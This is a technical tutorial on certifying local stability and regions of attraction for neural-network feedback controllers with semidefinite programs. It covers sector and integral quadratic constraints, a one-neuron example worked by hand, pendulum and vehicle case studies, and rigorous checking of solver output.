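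The proof telescopes like Lyapunov's argument. Both $w$ and $p$ increase with $v$, so $w$ is an increasing function of $p$ that passes through zero. Its integral from 0 to $p$ is a convex function $G$ with $G(0) = 0$ and $G \ge 0$. A convex function lies above its tangents, so $G(p_{k-1}) \ge G(p_k) + w_k(p_{k-1} - p_k)$, and therefore

$$w_k(p_k - p_{k-1}) \ge G(p_k) - G(p_{k-1}).$$

Adding these inequalities from $k = 0$ to $N$ leaves $G(p_N) - G(0)$ on the right, which is non-negative.

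The off-by-one constraint is an example of an integral quadratic constraint (IQC). To state one, pass the inputs and outputs of the nonlinearity through a linear filter that starts at rest, call the filter's output $r(k)$, and require

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N} r(k)^\top M\, r(k) \ge 0$$

for a fixed symmetric matrix $M$. For the off-by-one constraint the filter stores $p_{k-1}$. A sector constraint, which holds at every time step separately, is an IQC whose filter has no memory. The word "integral" comes from continuous time, where an integral takes the place of the sum. Control theorists call an IQC hard if the sum is non-negative for every finite $N$ and soft if they can guarantee this only for the infinite sum. The hard kind fits easily into a Lyapunov proof, which adds up the decrease in $V$ over finite stretches of a trajectory.

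Nothing in the telescoping argument requires neighbouring time steps. Comparing $p_k$ with $p_{k-\tau}$ works for any delay $\tau$, and weighting the comparisons gives

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N} w_k\Big(p_k - \sum_{\tau \ge 1} h_\tau\, p_{k-\tau}\Big) \ge 0, \qquad h_\tau \ge 0, \quad \sum_{\tau \ge 1} h_\tau \le 1,$$

with $p$ equal to zero before time 0. These are Zames–Falb constraints, after the control theorists George Zames and Peter Falb, and setting $h_1 = 1$ recovers the off-by-one constraint. For odd functions such as tanh the weights may also be negative, provided that their absolute values add up to at most 1. The general class includes comparisons with future time steps, which usually give soft constraints. The solver can choose the weights $h_\tau$ along with the other multipliers, so it decides how much each delay counts.

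Newton and Papachristodoulou report that earlier work using Zames–Falb multipliers obtained better stability guarantees and larger certified regions of attraction. But the filter has memory, so the Lyapunov function must depend on the stored values as well as on the state. The off-by-one constraint adds one stored value for each neuron, so applying it to all 64 neurons of the pendulum controller would enlarge $P$ from a 2-by-2 matrix to at least a 66-by-66 one. In that example, Yin and colleagues use the constraint only for the gravity term $\theta - \sin\theta$, and describe the network's activations by local sectors alone, with one multiplier per neuron.

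## Assembling and solving the semidefinite program

Once every neuron has a sector, we still need to find $P$ and the multipliers and to guarantee that the loop never leaves the region where the sectors hold. Yin and colleagues do all of this with one SDP, in a theorem that dates from 2020 and appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* in 2022. Later work still builds on its local-sector condition. For example, *Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) adds the same term to a stability condition for loops with delays and uncertain parameters.

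### The theorem for a linear plant

Everything except $P$ and the multipliers must have a fixed numerical value before the solver runs. The user solves $x_* = Ax_* + B\pi(x_*)$ for the equilibrium $x_*$, then passes $x_*$ through the network once to get the neurons' equilibrium inputs $v_*$ and outputs $w_*$.

The user then picks an upper bound $\bar v_i$ for the input of each first-layer neuron. The lower bound is $2v_{*,i} - \bar v_i$, the same distance below the equilibrium value $v_{*,i}$, because an ellipsoid centred on $x_*$ extends equally far in opposite directions. Interval bound propagation uses these bounds to compute bounds for the later layers, and together they give the sector slopes $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ for every neuron.

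Write $\tilde x = x - x_*$, and define $\tilde u$, $\tilde v$ and $\tilde w$ in the same way. Without its bias column, the matrix $N$ that collects the linear part of the network splits into four blocks:

$$\begin{bmatrix} \tilde u \\ \tilde v \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} N_{ux} & N_{uw} \\ N_{vx} & N_{vw} \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} \tilde x \\ \tilde w \end{bmatrix}.$$

From these blocks we build two matrices,

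$$R_V = \begin{bmatrix} I & 0 \\ N_{ux} & N_{uw} \end{bmatrix}, \qquad R_\varphi = \begin{bmatrix} N_{vx} & N_{vw} \\ 0 & I \end{bmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $(\tilde x, \tilde w)$ by $R_V$ gives the state and the command, and multiplying it by $R_\varphi$ gives the inputs and outputs of all neurons. Finally, let $S(\lambda)$ be the symmetric matrix of the weighted sector constraints, so that

$$\begin{bmatrix} \tilde v \\ \tilde w \end{bmatrix}^\top S(\lambda) \begin{bmatrix} \tilde v \\ \tilde w \end{bmatrix} = \sum_j \lambda_j\,(\tilde w_j - \alpha_j \tilde v_j)(\beta_j \tilde v_j - \tilde w_j).$$

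The program minimises $\operatorname{trace}(P)$ over $P \succ 0$ and $\lambda \ge 0$, subject to the main LMI

$$R_V^\top \begin{bmatrix} A^\top P A - P & A^\top P B \\ B^\top P A & B^\top P B \end{bmatrix} R_V + R_\varphi^\top S(\lambda) R_\varphi \prec 0$$

and one small LMI for each of the $n_1$ neurons in the first layer,

$$\begin{bmatrix} (\bar v_i - v_{*,i})^2 & W^1_i \\ (W^1_i)^\top & P \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0, \qquad i = 1, \dots, n_1,$$

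where $W^1_i$ is row $i$ of the first weight matrix and $\succeq$ allows the smallest eigenvalue to be zero. According to the theorem, if some $P$ and $\lambda$ meet these conditions, then $x_*$ is asymptotically stable and the ellipsoid

$$\mathcal{E} = \{x : (x - x_*)^\top P\,(x - x_*) \le 1\}$$

lies inside its region of attraction. For a linear plant with two states and a network of two layers of 32 neurons, the main LMI is a 66-by-66 matrix, and there are 32 small LMIs of size 3 by 3.

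The main LMI is the S-procedure condition with one sector constraint for each neuron. The small LMIs keep the ellipsoid inside the boxes. For a state in $\mathcal{E}$, the vector $P^{1/2}\tilde x$ has length at most 1, where $P^{1/2}$ is the symmetric square root of $P$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds how far a first-layer input can move from its equilibrium value:

$$|W^1_i \tilde x| = \big|\big(W^1_i P^{-1/2}\big)\big(P^{1/2}\tilde x\big)\big| \le \sqrt{W^1_i P^{-1} (W^1_i)^\top}.$$

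Some state in the ellipsoid attains this bound, so the ellipsoid fits in the box for neuron $i$ exactly when $W^1_i P^{-1} (W^1_i)^\top \le (\bar v_i - v_{*,i})^2$. This inequality is not linear in the unknowns because it contains the inverse of $P$. A standard identity, the Schur complement, converts it to the small LMI, which is linear in $P$. The later layers need no small LMIs because interval bound propagation already covers them.

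### What minimising the trace does

The main LMI does not fix the scale of $P$. If $P$ and $\lambda$ satisfy it, so do $P/10$ and $\lambda/10$, and dividing $P$ by 10 makes the ellipsoid larger. The small LMIs limit its size by keeping it inside the boxes.

An ellipsoid with semi-axes $a_1, \dots, a_n$ has $\operatorname{trace}(P) = \sum_i 1/a_i^2$. Minimising the trace therefore lengthens the axes, but the shortest ones dominate the sum. In two dimensions, semi-axes of 1 and 10 give a trace of 1.01, while a circle of radius 1.5 gives 0.89. The solver would return the circle, although the ellipse has more than four times its area. The result also depends on the units of the state, since measuring a distance in centimetres instead of metres changes how much it contributes to the trace.

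The volume of the ellipsoid does not have these defects. It is proportional to $\sqrt{\det(P^{-1})}$, so maximising it means minimising $\log\det P$. But this function is concave in $P$, so minimising it is not a convex problem. The trace is linear, so it suits an SDP. Yin and colleagues mention that other measures related to the volume could replace the trace.

### Why the proof is not circular

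The order of events in time keeps the argument from being circular. The sectors hold only while the first-layer inputs stay in their boxes. The small LMIs guarantee this only while the state is in the ellipsoid $\mathcal{E}$, and the state stays there only because the sectors hold. Suppose the state is in $\mathcal{E}$ at time $k$.

1. By the small LMIs, every first-layer input at time $k$ lies in its box. This step is pure geometry and does not involve the plant.
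2. Interval bound propagation bounds the inputs of all later layers at time $k$, so every neuron satisfies its local sector constraint at that time.
3. Multiply the main LMI from both sides by $(\tilde x_k, \tilde w_k)$. Because the inequality is strict, there is an $\varepsilon > 0$ such that
$$V(x_{k+1}) - V(x_k) + \sum_j \lambda_j\,(\tilde w_j - \alpha_j \tilde v_j)(\beta_j \tilde v_j - \tilde w_j) \le -\varepsilon\|\tilde x_k\|^2.$$
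The sum is non-negative by step 2, so $V(x_{k+1}) \le V(x_k) - \varepsilon\|\tilde x_k\|^2$.
4. Since $V(x_k) \le 1$, it follows that $V(x_{k+1}) \le 1$. The state is in $\mathcal{E}$ at time $k+1$ too.

The argument uses no information about the state at time $k+1$ before deriving it in step 4, so the ellipsoid is invariant, meaning that a trajectory that starts in it never leaves. The inequality in step 3 therefore holds at every time, and Lyapunov's telescoping sum gives $\tilde x_k \to 0$. Every smaller level set of $V$ is invariant for the same reason, so trajectories that start close to the equilibrium stay close to it.

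*Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2025) also bases its estimate on invariance. Its algorithm searches the level sets of a Lyapunov function and returns the largest invariant one it finds, whereas the SDP chooses the ellipsoid's shape and size together.

### A loop with one neuron, worked by hand

Take the plant $x^+ = 1.2x + u$, which has one state and diverges without control, and the network $u = -0.8\tanh(x)$. The closed loop is

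$$x^+ = 1.2x - 0.8\tanh(x).$$

Near the origin, the system behaves like $x^+ = 0.4x$ and converges quickly. Far from the origin, the command saturates at $\pm 0.8$, which is too small to offset the state's growth of 20% per step. The boundary is at the nonzero fixed points, where $0.2x = 0.8\tanh(x)$, which gives $x \approx \pm 3.997$. For $x$ between 0 and the positive fixed point, the next state is smaller than $x$ but still positive, so the trajectory decreases steadily to zero. The region of attraction is therefore the open interval $(-3.997,\ 3.997)$, to three decimals.

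With $V = Px^2$ and $w = \tanh(x)$,

$$\Delta V = P(1.2x - 0.8w)^2 - Px^2 = 0.44P\,x^2 - 1.92P\,xw + 0.64P\,w^2.$$

Adding the sector constraint $\lambda(w - \alpha x)(x - w)$ gives the matrix of the main LMI:

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 0.44P - \alpha\lambda & -0.96P + \tfrac{1+\alpha}{2}\lambda \\ -0.96P + \tfrac{1+\alpha}{2}\lambda & 0.64P - \lambda \end{bmatrix}.$$

The first attempt uses the global sector, where $\alpha = 0$. The top left entry of $M$ is then $0.44P$, which is positive for every $\lambda$, so $M$ cannot be negative definite. The test fails because the global sector allows $w = 0$, and the plant diverges without a command. A better method would not succeed here either, because the loop diverges from some states.

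Now restrict the state to $|x| \le 2$. The lower slope becomes $\alpha = \tanh(2)/2 \approx 0.482$. The neuron's input is $x$ itself, so $W^1_1 = 1$ and the only small LMI is

$$\begin{bmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 1 & P \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad P \ge 0.25.$$

Minimising the trace means taking $P = 0.25$, if the main LMI permits it. With $\lambda = 0.325$,

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} -0.04665 & 0.000825 \\ 0.000825 & -0.165 \end{bmatrix}.$$

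Both diagonal entries are negative and the determinant is about 0.0077, so $M \prec 0$. The certificate covers the whole level set $0.25x^2 \le 1$, which is the interval $|x| \le 2$. Any multiplier $\lambda$ between about 0.27 and 2.24 works with this $P$.

Without the small LMI, the program can return a false certificate. If both unknowns are scaled down to $P = 0.04$ and $\lambda = 0.052$ while $\alpha$ stays at $0.482$, the matrix $M$ is still negative definite and the level set becomes $|x| \le 5$. But a trajectory that starts at 4.5 moves to 4.60 and then grows without limit. The sector $[0.482, 1]$ doesn't hold at 4.5, so the main LMI gives no information there. The small LMI excludes this certificate because $0.04 < 0.25$.

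How far can the bound go? Put $\mu = \lambda/P$. The determinant of $M$, divided by $P^2$, is

$$-\tfrac{(1-\alpha)^2}{4}\,\mu^2 + (0.52 + 0.32\alpha)\,\mu - 0.64.$$

This quadratic in $\mu$ takes positive values only if its discriminant is positive, which requires $0.52 + 0.32\alpha > 0.8(1 - \alpha)$, or $\alpha > 0.25$. Some values of $\mu$ then make $M$ negative definite. Since $\alpha = \tanh(\bar x)/\bar x$ for the bound $|x| \le \bar x$, the condition is $\tanh(\bar x) > \bar x/4$. The true boundary satisfies $\tanh(\bar x) = \bar x/4$, so the method succeeds for every bound below 3.997.

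| Bound $\bar x$ | Lower slope $\alpha$ | Ratios $\lambda/P$ that work (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.85 to 53 |
| 2 | 0.482 | 1.06 to 9.0 |
| 3 | 0.332 | 1.34 to 4.3 |
| 3.9 | 0.256 | 1.85 to 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.2498 | none |

This exactness is special to the case of one neuron and one state. The region of attraction and every level set of $V$ are intervals centred on the origin, so a level set can match the region exactly. The S-procedure is lossless because there is only one constraint, and interval bound propagation adds no error because the neuron's input is the state itself. With two states, the region of attraction is generally not an ellipse. With many neurons, the sectors also allow combinations of outputs that no state produces.

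For larger problems, a modelling package takes over the bookkeeping. CVX, which runs in MATLAB, lets the user write the LMIs almost as they appear on paper and converts them to the form that a solver such as MOSEK expects. The one-neuron program is short:

```matlab
a = tanh(2)/2;
cvx_begin sdp
    variables P lam
    minimize( P )
    [0.44*P - a*lam,            -0.96*P + (1+a)/2*lam;
     -0.96*P + (1+a)/2*lam,     0.64*P - lam] <= -1e-6*eye(2);
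    [4, 1; 1, P] >= 0;
    lam >= 0;
cvx_end
```

Solvers work with non-strict inequalities, so a non-strict inequality with a margin of $10^{-6}$ replaces the strict one in the main LMI. In CVX's `sdp` mode, `<=` and `>=` between matrices denote semidefinite ordering rather than entrywise comparison.

### The pendulum: bounding gravity and the motor limit

The theorem above assumes a linear plant, but a real pendulum is nonlinear. Yin and colleagues prove a second theorem for plants with a perturbation, which can be a nonlinearity, a delay or unmodeled dynamics. The perturbation has its own quadratic constraints, which enter the main LMI alongside those for the neurons.

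Their pendulum obeys

$$ml^2\,\ddot\theta = mgl\sin\theta - 0.5\,\dot\theta + u,$$

where $m$ and $l$ are the mass and rod length given earlier and 0.5 is the friction coefficient. Put $\gamma = \theta - \sin\theta$ and replace $\sin\theta$ with $\theta - \gamma$. Writing $\omega$ for the angular velocity and taking a simple Euler step of 0.02 seconds gives

$$\theta^+ = \theta + 0.02\,\omega, \qquad \omega^+ = 0.392\,\theta + 0.733\,\omega + 0.533\,u - 0.392\,\gamma.$$

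Everything here is linear in $\theta$, $\omega$, $u$ and $\gamma$. For $|\theta| \le \bar\theta$ with $\bar\theta$ up to $\pi$, the ratio $\gamma/\theta$ is largest at $\theta = \pm\bar\theta$, so the sector of the gravity term is $[0,\ (\bar\theta - \sin\bar\theta)/\bar\theta]$. The slope of $\gamma$ is $1 - \cos\theta$.

| Largest angle $\bar\theta$ | Upper sector bound | Upper slope bound |
|---|---|---|
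| 0.73 rad (42°) | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| 2.5 rad (143°) | 0.761 | 1.80 |
| 3.14 rad (180°) | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Yin and colleagues limit the angle to 0.73 radians, about 42 degrees, in the analysis with the 0.7 Nm motor. At that angle, the linear model overstates the pull of gravity by less than 9% of $\theta$, so the sector adds little uncertainty. At 143 degrees, the proof has to cover any gravitational pull from a quarter of the linear value to all of it. *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (2025) uses the same formula to bound the same term for network controllers that update the command at irregular times.

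Another small LMI enforces the assumption $|\theta| \le 0.73$ throughout the certified region. It has $0.73^2$ in the corner, and the row that picks out $\theta$ replaces $W^1_i$. The certified region therefore cannot extend past 42 degrees from upright, even if the loop recovers from larger angles.

The motor limit is the remaining nonlinearity. If the network commands more than 0.7 Nm, the motor delivers 0.7. Let $s$ be the torque delivered for a command $u$. Interval bound propagation through the output layer gives the largest command $\bar u$ that the network can issue while its first-layer inputs stay in their boxes. When $\bar u$ exceeds the limit $u_{\max}$, the graph of the saturation function lies between two lines through the origin:

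$$\Big(s - \frac{u_{\max}}{\bar u}\,u\Big)(u - s) \ge 0 \quad\text{for } |u| \le \bar u.$$

If $\bar u$ were 1.4 Nm, for example, the sector would be $[0.5, 1]$. If $\bar u$ is below 0.7 Nm, the motor never saturates within the boxes, so $s = u$. The boxes on the first layer therefore limit this sector too, and loose interval bounds make it wider than necessary.

A different constraint avoids the bound on the command. For any number $\ell$ with $|\ell| \le u_{\max}$,

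$$(s - u)(\ell - s) \ge 0.$$

If the motor isn't saturated, the first factor is zero. If it saturates at $u_{\max}$, both factors are negative or zero, and at $-u_{\max}$ both are positive or zero. Letting $\ell = Lx$ depend linearly on the state keeps the constraint quadratic and makes it tight at the origin. The ellipsoid must then lie in the region where $|Lx| \le u_{\max}$, and small LMIs again enforce this. *Stabilization of Nonlinear Systems with State-Dependent Representation* (2025) handles saturation with a lemma of this type, the generalised sector lemma, though its controller is linear feedback, not a network.

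### Constraints with memory in the proof

With the off-by-one constraint on the gravity term, the Lyapunov function $V$ becomes quadratic in the extended state $\zeta = (x, \psi)$, where $\psi$ is the filter's stored value. Because the constraint bounds only a sum over time, $V$ may rise at some steps.

The proof still works with sums. Add up the main inequality from time 0 to time $N$. The sector terms and the off-by-one sum are non-negative, so

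$$V(\zeta_{N+1}) \le V(\zeta_0) - \varepsilon\sum_{k=0}^{N}\|\tilde\zeta_k\|^2.$$

Hence $V$ never rises above its starting value, and the extended state stays in its ellipsoid. The same induction as before can justify using the local bounds. If the state has satisfied them up to time $N$, the constraints hold up to time $N$, and the inequality places the next state in the ellipsoid. The induction needs a hard constraint, because a soft one would require knowledge of the whole future trajectory at each step.

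The filter state $\psi$ starts at its equilibrium value, so the certificate covers the starting plant states in the corresponding slice of the extended ellipsoid. If $P_x$ is the block of $P$ for the plant's state, this slice is $\tilde x^\top P_x \tilde x \le 1$, and the objective becomes $\operatorname{trace}(P_x)$. Once $\psi$ moves away from equilibrium, the plant's state can leave the slice, but it stays within the projection of the full ellipsoid onto the plant's state space, which contains the slice. The small LMIs use the full $P$, so they keep the whole projection inside the boxes.

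### The vehicle: what the off-by-one constraint adds

In the paper's other experiment, the controller keeps a car in its lane at 28 m/s. The state consists of the distance to the lane edge, the heading error, and the rates of change of both. The controller sets the steering angle of the front wheels, which saturates at 30 degrees. It again has two layers of 32 tanh neurons and was trained by reinforcement learning.

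The plant also has an unknown steering error $a$, so the actual steering angle is $s + a$, where $s$ is the saturated command. The error is the output of an unknown stable linear system driven by $s$, with a gain of at most 0.1. The simplest constraint for such a system is $\sum_{k=0}^{N}(0.01\,s_k^2 - a_k^2) \ge 0$ for every $N$. A certificate that uses this constraint holds for every such error.

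Yin and colleagues analysed the car on a straight road, where the equilibrium is zero, and assumed that every first-layer input stays within $\pm 0.6$. They solved the problem once with only local sector constraints on the activations and once with off-by-one constraints added.

| Quantity | Local sectors only | With off-by-one constraints |
|---|---|---|
| $\operatorname{trace}(P_x)$, bound 0.6 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
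| $\det(P_x^{-1})$, bound 0.6 | $3.2 \times 10^5$ | $1.1 \times 10^6$ |
| Largest feasible input bound | 0.67 | 1.4 |

The determinant rises by a factor of about 3.4. The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of the determinant, not to the determinant itself as the paper states, so the certified region grew by about 85%. This is an average increase of 17% in the length of each of the four axes.

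Both ellipsoids had to fit inside the same boxes, so the gain comes from the shapes of $P$ that the main LMI permits, not from a wider search region. The off-by-one constraint excludes activation outputs that jump about from one step to the next. The LMI then permits more shapes than it does with sectors alone, and some of them fill the boxes better.

The increase in the largest feasible input bound, from 0.67 with sectors alone to 1.4 with the off-by-one constraint, is more striking. The first-layer sector is $[0.873, 1]$ at the smaller bound and $[0.632, 1]$ at the larger, nearly three times as wide, and the sectors in the second layer and the steering limit widen with it. With sectors alone, the proof fails as soon as the network departs noticeably from a linear controller. With the off-by-one constraint, it still holds for much larger departures. The constraint also makes $P$ larger,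 with at least 68 rows if it covers all 64 neurons. These figures come from a single trained network, so they show that the constraint can help a good deal but not how much it helps on average.

*Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2020) uses the same vehicle model with a smaller network, two layers of 10 tanh neurons, and enforces the stability condition during training. Training trades off the size of the region against how accurately the network reproduces its expert's commands. Raising the weight on size from 100 to 500 increased the determinant from 543 to 663, which is about 10% more volume, but made the network less accurate.

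More detailed constraints across time steps now exist for ReLU networks, but only for one neuron at a time. *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2025) derives a class of hard constraints for a scalar ReLU and proves that this class contains all Zames–Falb multipliers for the slope range $[0, 1]$. The paper lists the extension to many ReLUs as future work.

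### Choosing the input bound

Raising the bound on the first-layer inputs lets the small LMIs admit a larger ellipsoid, but it also widens the sectors, so fewer matrices $P$ satisfy the main LMI. In the one-neuron loop, the only possible shape is an interval, and the certified interval grows with the bound until the program suddenly becomes infeasible. With several states, the main LMI usually rules out good ellipsoid shapes well before that point, so a bound below the largest feasible one can give the largest certified region.

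The bound must be fixed before solving the semidefinite program. The sector slopes depend on the bound through tanh and the interval calculation, and they multiply the unknown $\lambda$ in the main LMI, so treating the bound as another unknown would make the problem nonconvex.

In practice, the search over box sizes mentioned earlier can be done on a grid. It uses one number $\delta$ for the whole first layer, so that $\bar v_i = v_{*,i} + \delta$ for every neuron, and solves the SDP once for each trial value. For the vehicle with sector constraints alone, such a search can stop at $\delta = 0.67$. The pendulum has a second parameter of the same type, the angle bound $\bar\theta$, so its grid is two-dimensional.

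Using the same $\delta$ for every neuron is convenient, but it can give a neuron with small weights a wider box than it needs, because the other neurons' bounds limit the ellipsoid first. After a solve, $\sqrt{W^1_i P^{-1}(W^1_i)^\top}$ gives the range that neuron $i$'s input covers over the ellipsoid. Shrinking the neuron's box to that range narrows its sector without excluding the ellipsoid just found, and a second solve with the narrower sectors may find a better ellipsoid. A grid search over separate bounds for 32 neurons would be impractical, since ten values per neuron would require solving $10^{32}$ programs.

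Methods that don't use sectors can also require a choice of region. For example, *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* restricts its description of the network to a predetermined set when it searches for a local certificate.

Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, describe a method that needs neither an input bound nor a known equilibrium. They compare two trajectories of the same loop and look for a $P$ that proves the distance between them shrinks to zero. They describe the neurons by the slope range $[0, 1]$, which is valid for all inputs, so the method needs no boxes or small LMIs. It suits networks with biases, whose equilibrium may be hard to find or may not exist. But the result must hold for every pair of starting states. The one-neuron loop above fails this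 requirement, since a trajectory that starts at zero stays there and one that starts at 4 grows without limit. For loops that are stable only locally, the user must still choose an input bound.

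## Judging the answer the solver returns

A solver returns values for $P$ and the multipliers, together with a status such as "solved" or "infeasible". Neither status settles whether the closed loop is stable, because "solved" means only that the conditions hold up to a numerical tolerance, and "infeasible" means only that the solver found no certificate of the chosen kind.

### When the solver reports success

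Martin-Dorel and Roux (2017), in *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, explain why SDP solvers return only approximate answers. Most start from a positive semidefinite matrix that violates the program's equations, then reduce the violation step by step until it is small, typically around $10^{-8}$, though looser tolerances such as $10^{-6}$ are also common. In a stability program, one of these equations sets a slack matrix equal to $-M$, where $M$ is the matrix of the main LMI. The returned slack matrix is positive semidefinite but only approximately equal to $-M$, so $M$ can have a small positive eigenvalue.

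A solver can finish normally and still return an inaccurate answer. In VSDP's *Semidefinite Programming*, a page of worked examples for a MATLAB toolbox, SeDuMi solves a 3-by-3 minimisation problem without any warning. The primal value should not be below the dual value, but it is, by about $2 \times 10^{-6}$. Larger errors have been published. In *Numerical Computations and Proofs from Proof-Assistants to Aerospace Applications*, Roux (2025) shows that one published claim is false. It concerned a degree-six polynomial that was supposed to bound a set that a small two-variable program never leaves.

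The one-neuron loop $x^+ = 1.2x - 0.8\tanh(x)$ shows how a false certificate can pass. Its region of attraction ends at about 3.9973. Suppose someone claims a certificate for $|x| \le 3.9974$, with lower slope $\alpha \approx 0.249994$, $P = 0.0625814$ and $\lambda = 0.1335044$. The small LMI holds, and the main one has the matrix

$$M \approx \begin{bmatrix} -0.00583948 & 0.02336170 \\ 0.02336170 & -0.09345230 \end{bmatrix}.$$

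The determinant of $M$ is about $-6 \times 10^{-8}$, so its eigenvalues, about $-0.099$ and $+6 \times 10^{-7}$, have opposite signs. A solver that tolerates violations of $10^{-6}$ can still accept $M \preceq 0$. But the claimed interval contains the fixed point at 3.9973, and a state that starts there never moves.

The size of the bad eigenvalue also depends on the units. If we record the state in hundredths of the original unit, even a claim that the region extends to 4.5 can pass, with a largest eigenvalue of about $2 \times 10^{-7}$, although the true trajectory from 4.5 grows without limit. Changing the units never changes the sign of the largest eigenvalue, so the acceptance test should check the sign.

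To repair the certificate, lower the bound to 3.9 and round the slope down to $\alpha = 0.256$. With $P = 0.066$ and $\lambda = 0.14$,

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} -0.0068 & 0.02456 \\ 0.02456 & -0.09776 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \det M = 0.0000615744 > 0.$$

Both diagonal entries are negative, so $M \prec 0$. The small LMI holds because $3.9^2 \times 0.066 = 1.00386 > 1$. Every number here is a finite decimal, so this is an exact proof that all trajectories from $|x| \le 3.89$ converge.

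We may round $P$ and $\lambda$ freely because the check recomputes $M$ from the rounded values and does not use the slack matrix. *Certifying solutions of degenerate semidefinite programs* (2024) studies programs whose only solutions have irrational entries, so rounding cannot produce an exact solution. Strict LMIs avoid this problem because every matrix close enough to a solution is also a solution.

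The small LMIs are often violated slightly, because minimising the trace pushes $P$ to their boundary. Multiplying $P$ and all the multipliers by a number slightly above 1 fixes this, since it preserves the sign of the main LMI and shrinks the ellipsoid back into its boxes.

### Checking larger matrices rigorously

For a network of realistic size, a computer has to do this check. *Nonexistence of strongly regular graphs via multipoint spherical semidefinite bounds* (2026), a pure mathematics paper, uses a procedure that applies directly here. The procedure ignores the solver's reported status, converts every decimal in the output to an exact fraction, and factors each matrix as $LDL^\top$ in rational arithmetic, with $D$ diagonal. The matrix is positive definite exactly when all the diagonal entries of $D$ are positive.

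Fractions can grow very long in such calculations. Martin-Dorel and Roux use a faster test, due to Siegfried Rump, that needs only ordinary floating-point numbers. It subtracts a small number $c$ from each diagonal entry and runs a Cholesky factorisation, an algorithm that fails if it has to take the square root of a negative number. If the factorisation succeeds, the original matrix is positive definite, because $c$ is large enough to account for every rounding error the algorithm can make. For an $s$-by-$s$ matrix in double precision, $c$ is about $(s+1) \times 1.1 \times 10^{-16}$ times the trace. For the pendulum's 66-by-66 matrix, this is about $7 \times 10^{-15}$ times the trace, and the test takes on the order of $66^3$, or 290,000, operations.

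The entries of $M$ also contain rounding errors, since they are computed from products of weights, slopes and multipliers. Interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper bound through each operation, gives a limit $\delta$ on the error in any entry. A symmetric $s$-by-$s$ matrix whose entries are at most $\delta$ in absolute value has no eigenvalue larger than $s\delta$, so it is enough to show that $-M - s\delta I$ is positive definite.

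Sum-of-squares certificates need the same allowance because the solver satisfies their equality constraints only approximately. The polynomial must equal $z^\top Q z$, where $z$ is a vector of monomials and $Q \succeq 0$, but the solver matches the coefficients only to within some $\delta$. It is enough to check that $Q - s\delta I \succeq 0$, where $s$ is the number of rows in $Q$. With $s = 1000$ and $\delta = 10^{-8}$, the margin $s\delta$ is $10^{-5}$. Raw solver output often fails this test because solutions tend to lie near the boundary of the semidefinite cone, as *Improving the semidefinite programming bound for the kissing number* (2016) also notes. Roux's remedy, called padding, is to include $Q - s\delta I \succeq 0$ as a constraint in the original problem. His library ValidSDP, written with Martin-Dorel, then checks the result inside the proof assistant Rocq.

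Other tools compute error bounds for the optimal value. *VSDP* (Härter, Jansson and Lange, 2012) describes a toolbox that does this and accounts for all rounding errors. Jansson, Chaykin and Keil, in *Rigorous Error Bounds for the Optimal Value in Semidefinite Programming*, found that in many cases computing the bounds after the solve takes little computation compared with the solve itself. *Exact certification for conic optimization over quadratic modules* (2026) reviews these and other methods and confirms that solver tolerances alone provide no guarantee.

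The answer still needs checking even when the solver is formally verified. *Formally Verified Semidefinite Programming* (Hart, 2026) presents what appears to be the first such solver, with a machine-checked proof that its answers have small residuals whenever it stops normally. However, the proof treats floating-point operations as exact, and small residuals do not rule out the false certificate described above.

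None of these tests can detect that $M$ describes the wrong loop, but two further checks help. The first is to recompute the range of each first-layer input over the ellipsoid, $\sqrt{W^1_i P^{-1}(W^1_i)^\top}$, and confirm that the sector slopes are valid on the resulting intervals, with every bound rounded outward. This would expose a forgotten small LMI. The second is to simulate the original plant and network, rather than the matrices in the program, from states on the edge of the ellipsoid. Zhang and Xu, in *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties* (2025), do this with randomly chosen edge states, and all their trajectories converge.

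The runs must be long enough to show slow growth. The one-neuron loop's state starts at 3.9974, is still below 3.998 after ten steps, and passes 4.8 only after about fifty.

### When the solver reports that the program is infeasible

Korda stresses that an infeasible program does not show that the loop is unstable. Härter and colleagues' toolbox can compute a verified certificate of infeasibility. This certificate rules out a numerical mistake, but it proves only that this particular program has no solution. The checks below, done in order, separate the possible causes of infeasibility.

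| Check | Result | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues of the linearised loop | One exceeds 1 in magnitude | The loop is unstable | Retrain the network |
| Program with a very small input bound | Still infeasible | Bad scaling or a coding error | Rescale the states, try another solver |
| Simulations from the tested region | One does not converge | The region is too large | Lower the input bound |
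| Search for $P$ on sampled steps | No $P$ exists | A quadratic $V$ is too poor | Give $V$ memory or a higher degree |
| Search for $P$ on sampled steps | Some $P$ exists | The sectors are too loose | Tighten the bounds, add constraints |

The linearisation comes first because it is cheap and can end the search. For a network with two hidden layers, its matrix is

$$A + BW^3D^2W^2D^1W^1,$$

where $D^i$ is the diagonal matrix of the activations' derivatives at the equilibrium. If an eigenvalue exceeds 1 in magnitude, the equilibrium is unstable and no sound method can certify it. If all are below 1, the equilibrium is locally stable, whatever the SDP returns.

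For a tanh network that passes this test, the program must become feasible once the boxes are small enough. As a box shrinks, the chord slopes at the equilibrium approach the derivative, the sector narrows to a line, and the main LMI approaches that of a stable linear loop, which has a strict solution. (For a neuron with a nonzero equilibrium input, the upper bound must be the largest chord slope instead of 1.) Failure with a tiny box therefore suggests a numerical problem or a bug in the code. The argument does not apply to a ReLU whose equilibrium input is zero, because it has no derivative there and its sector never narrows.

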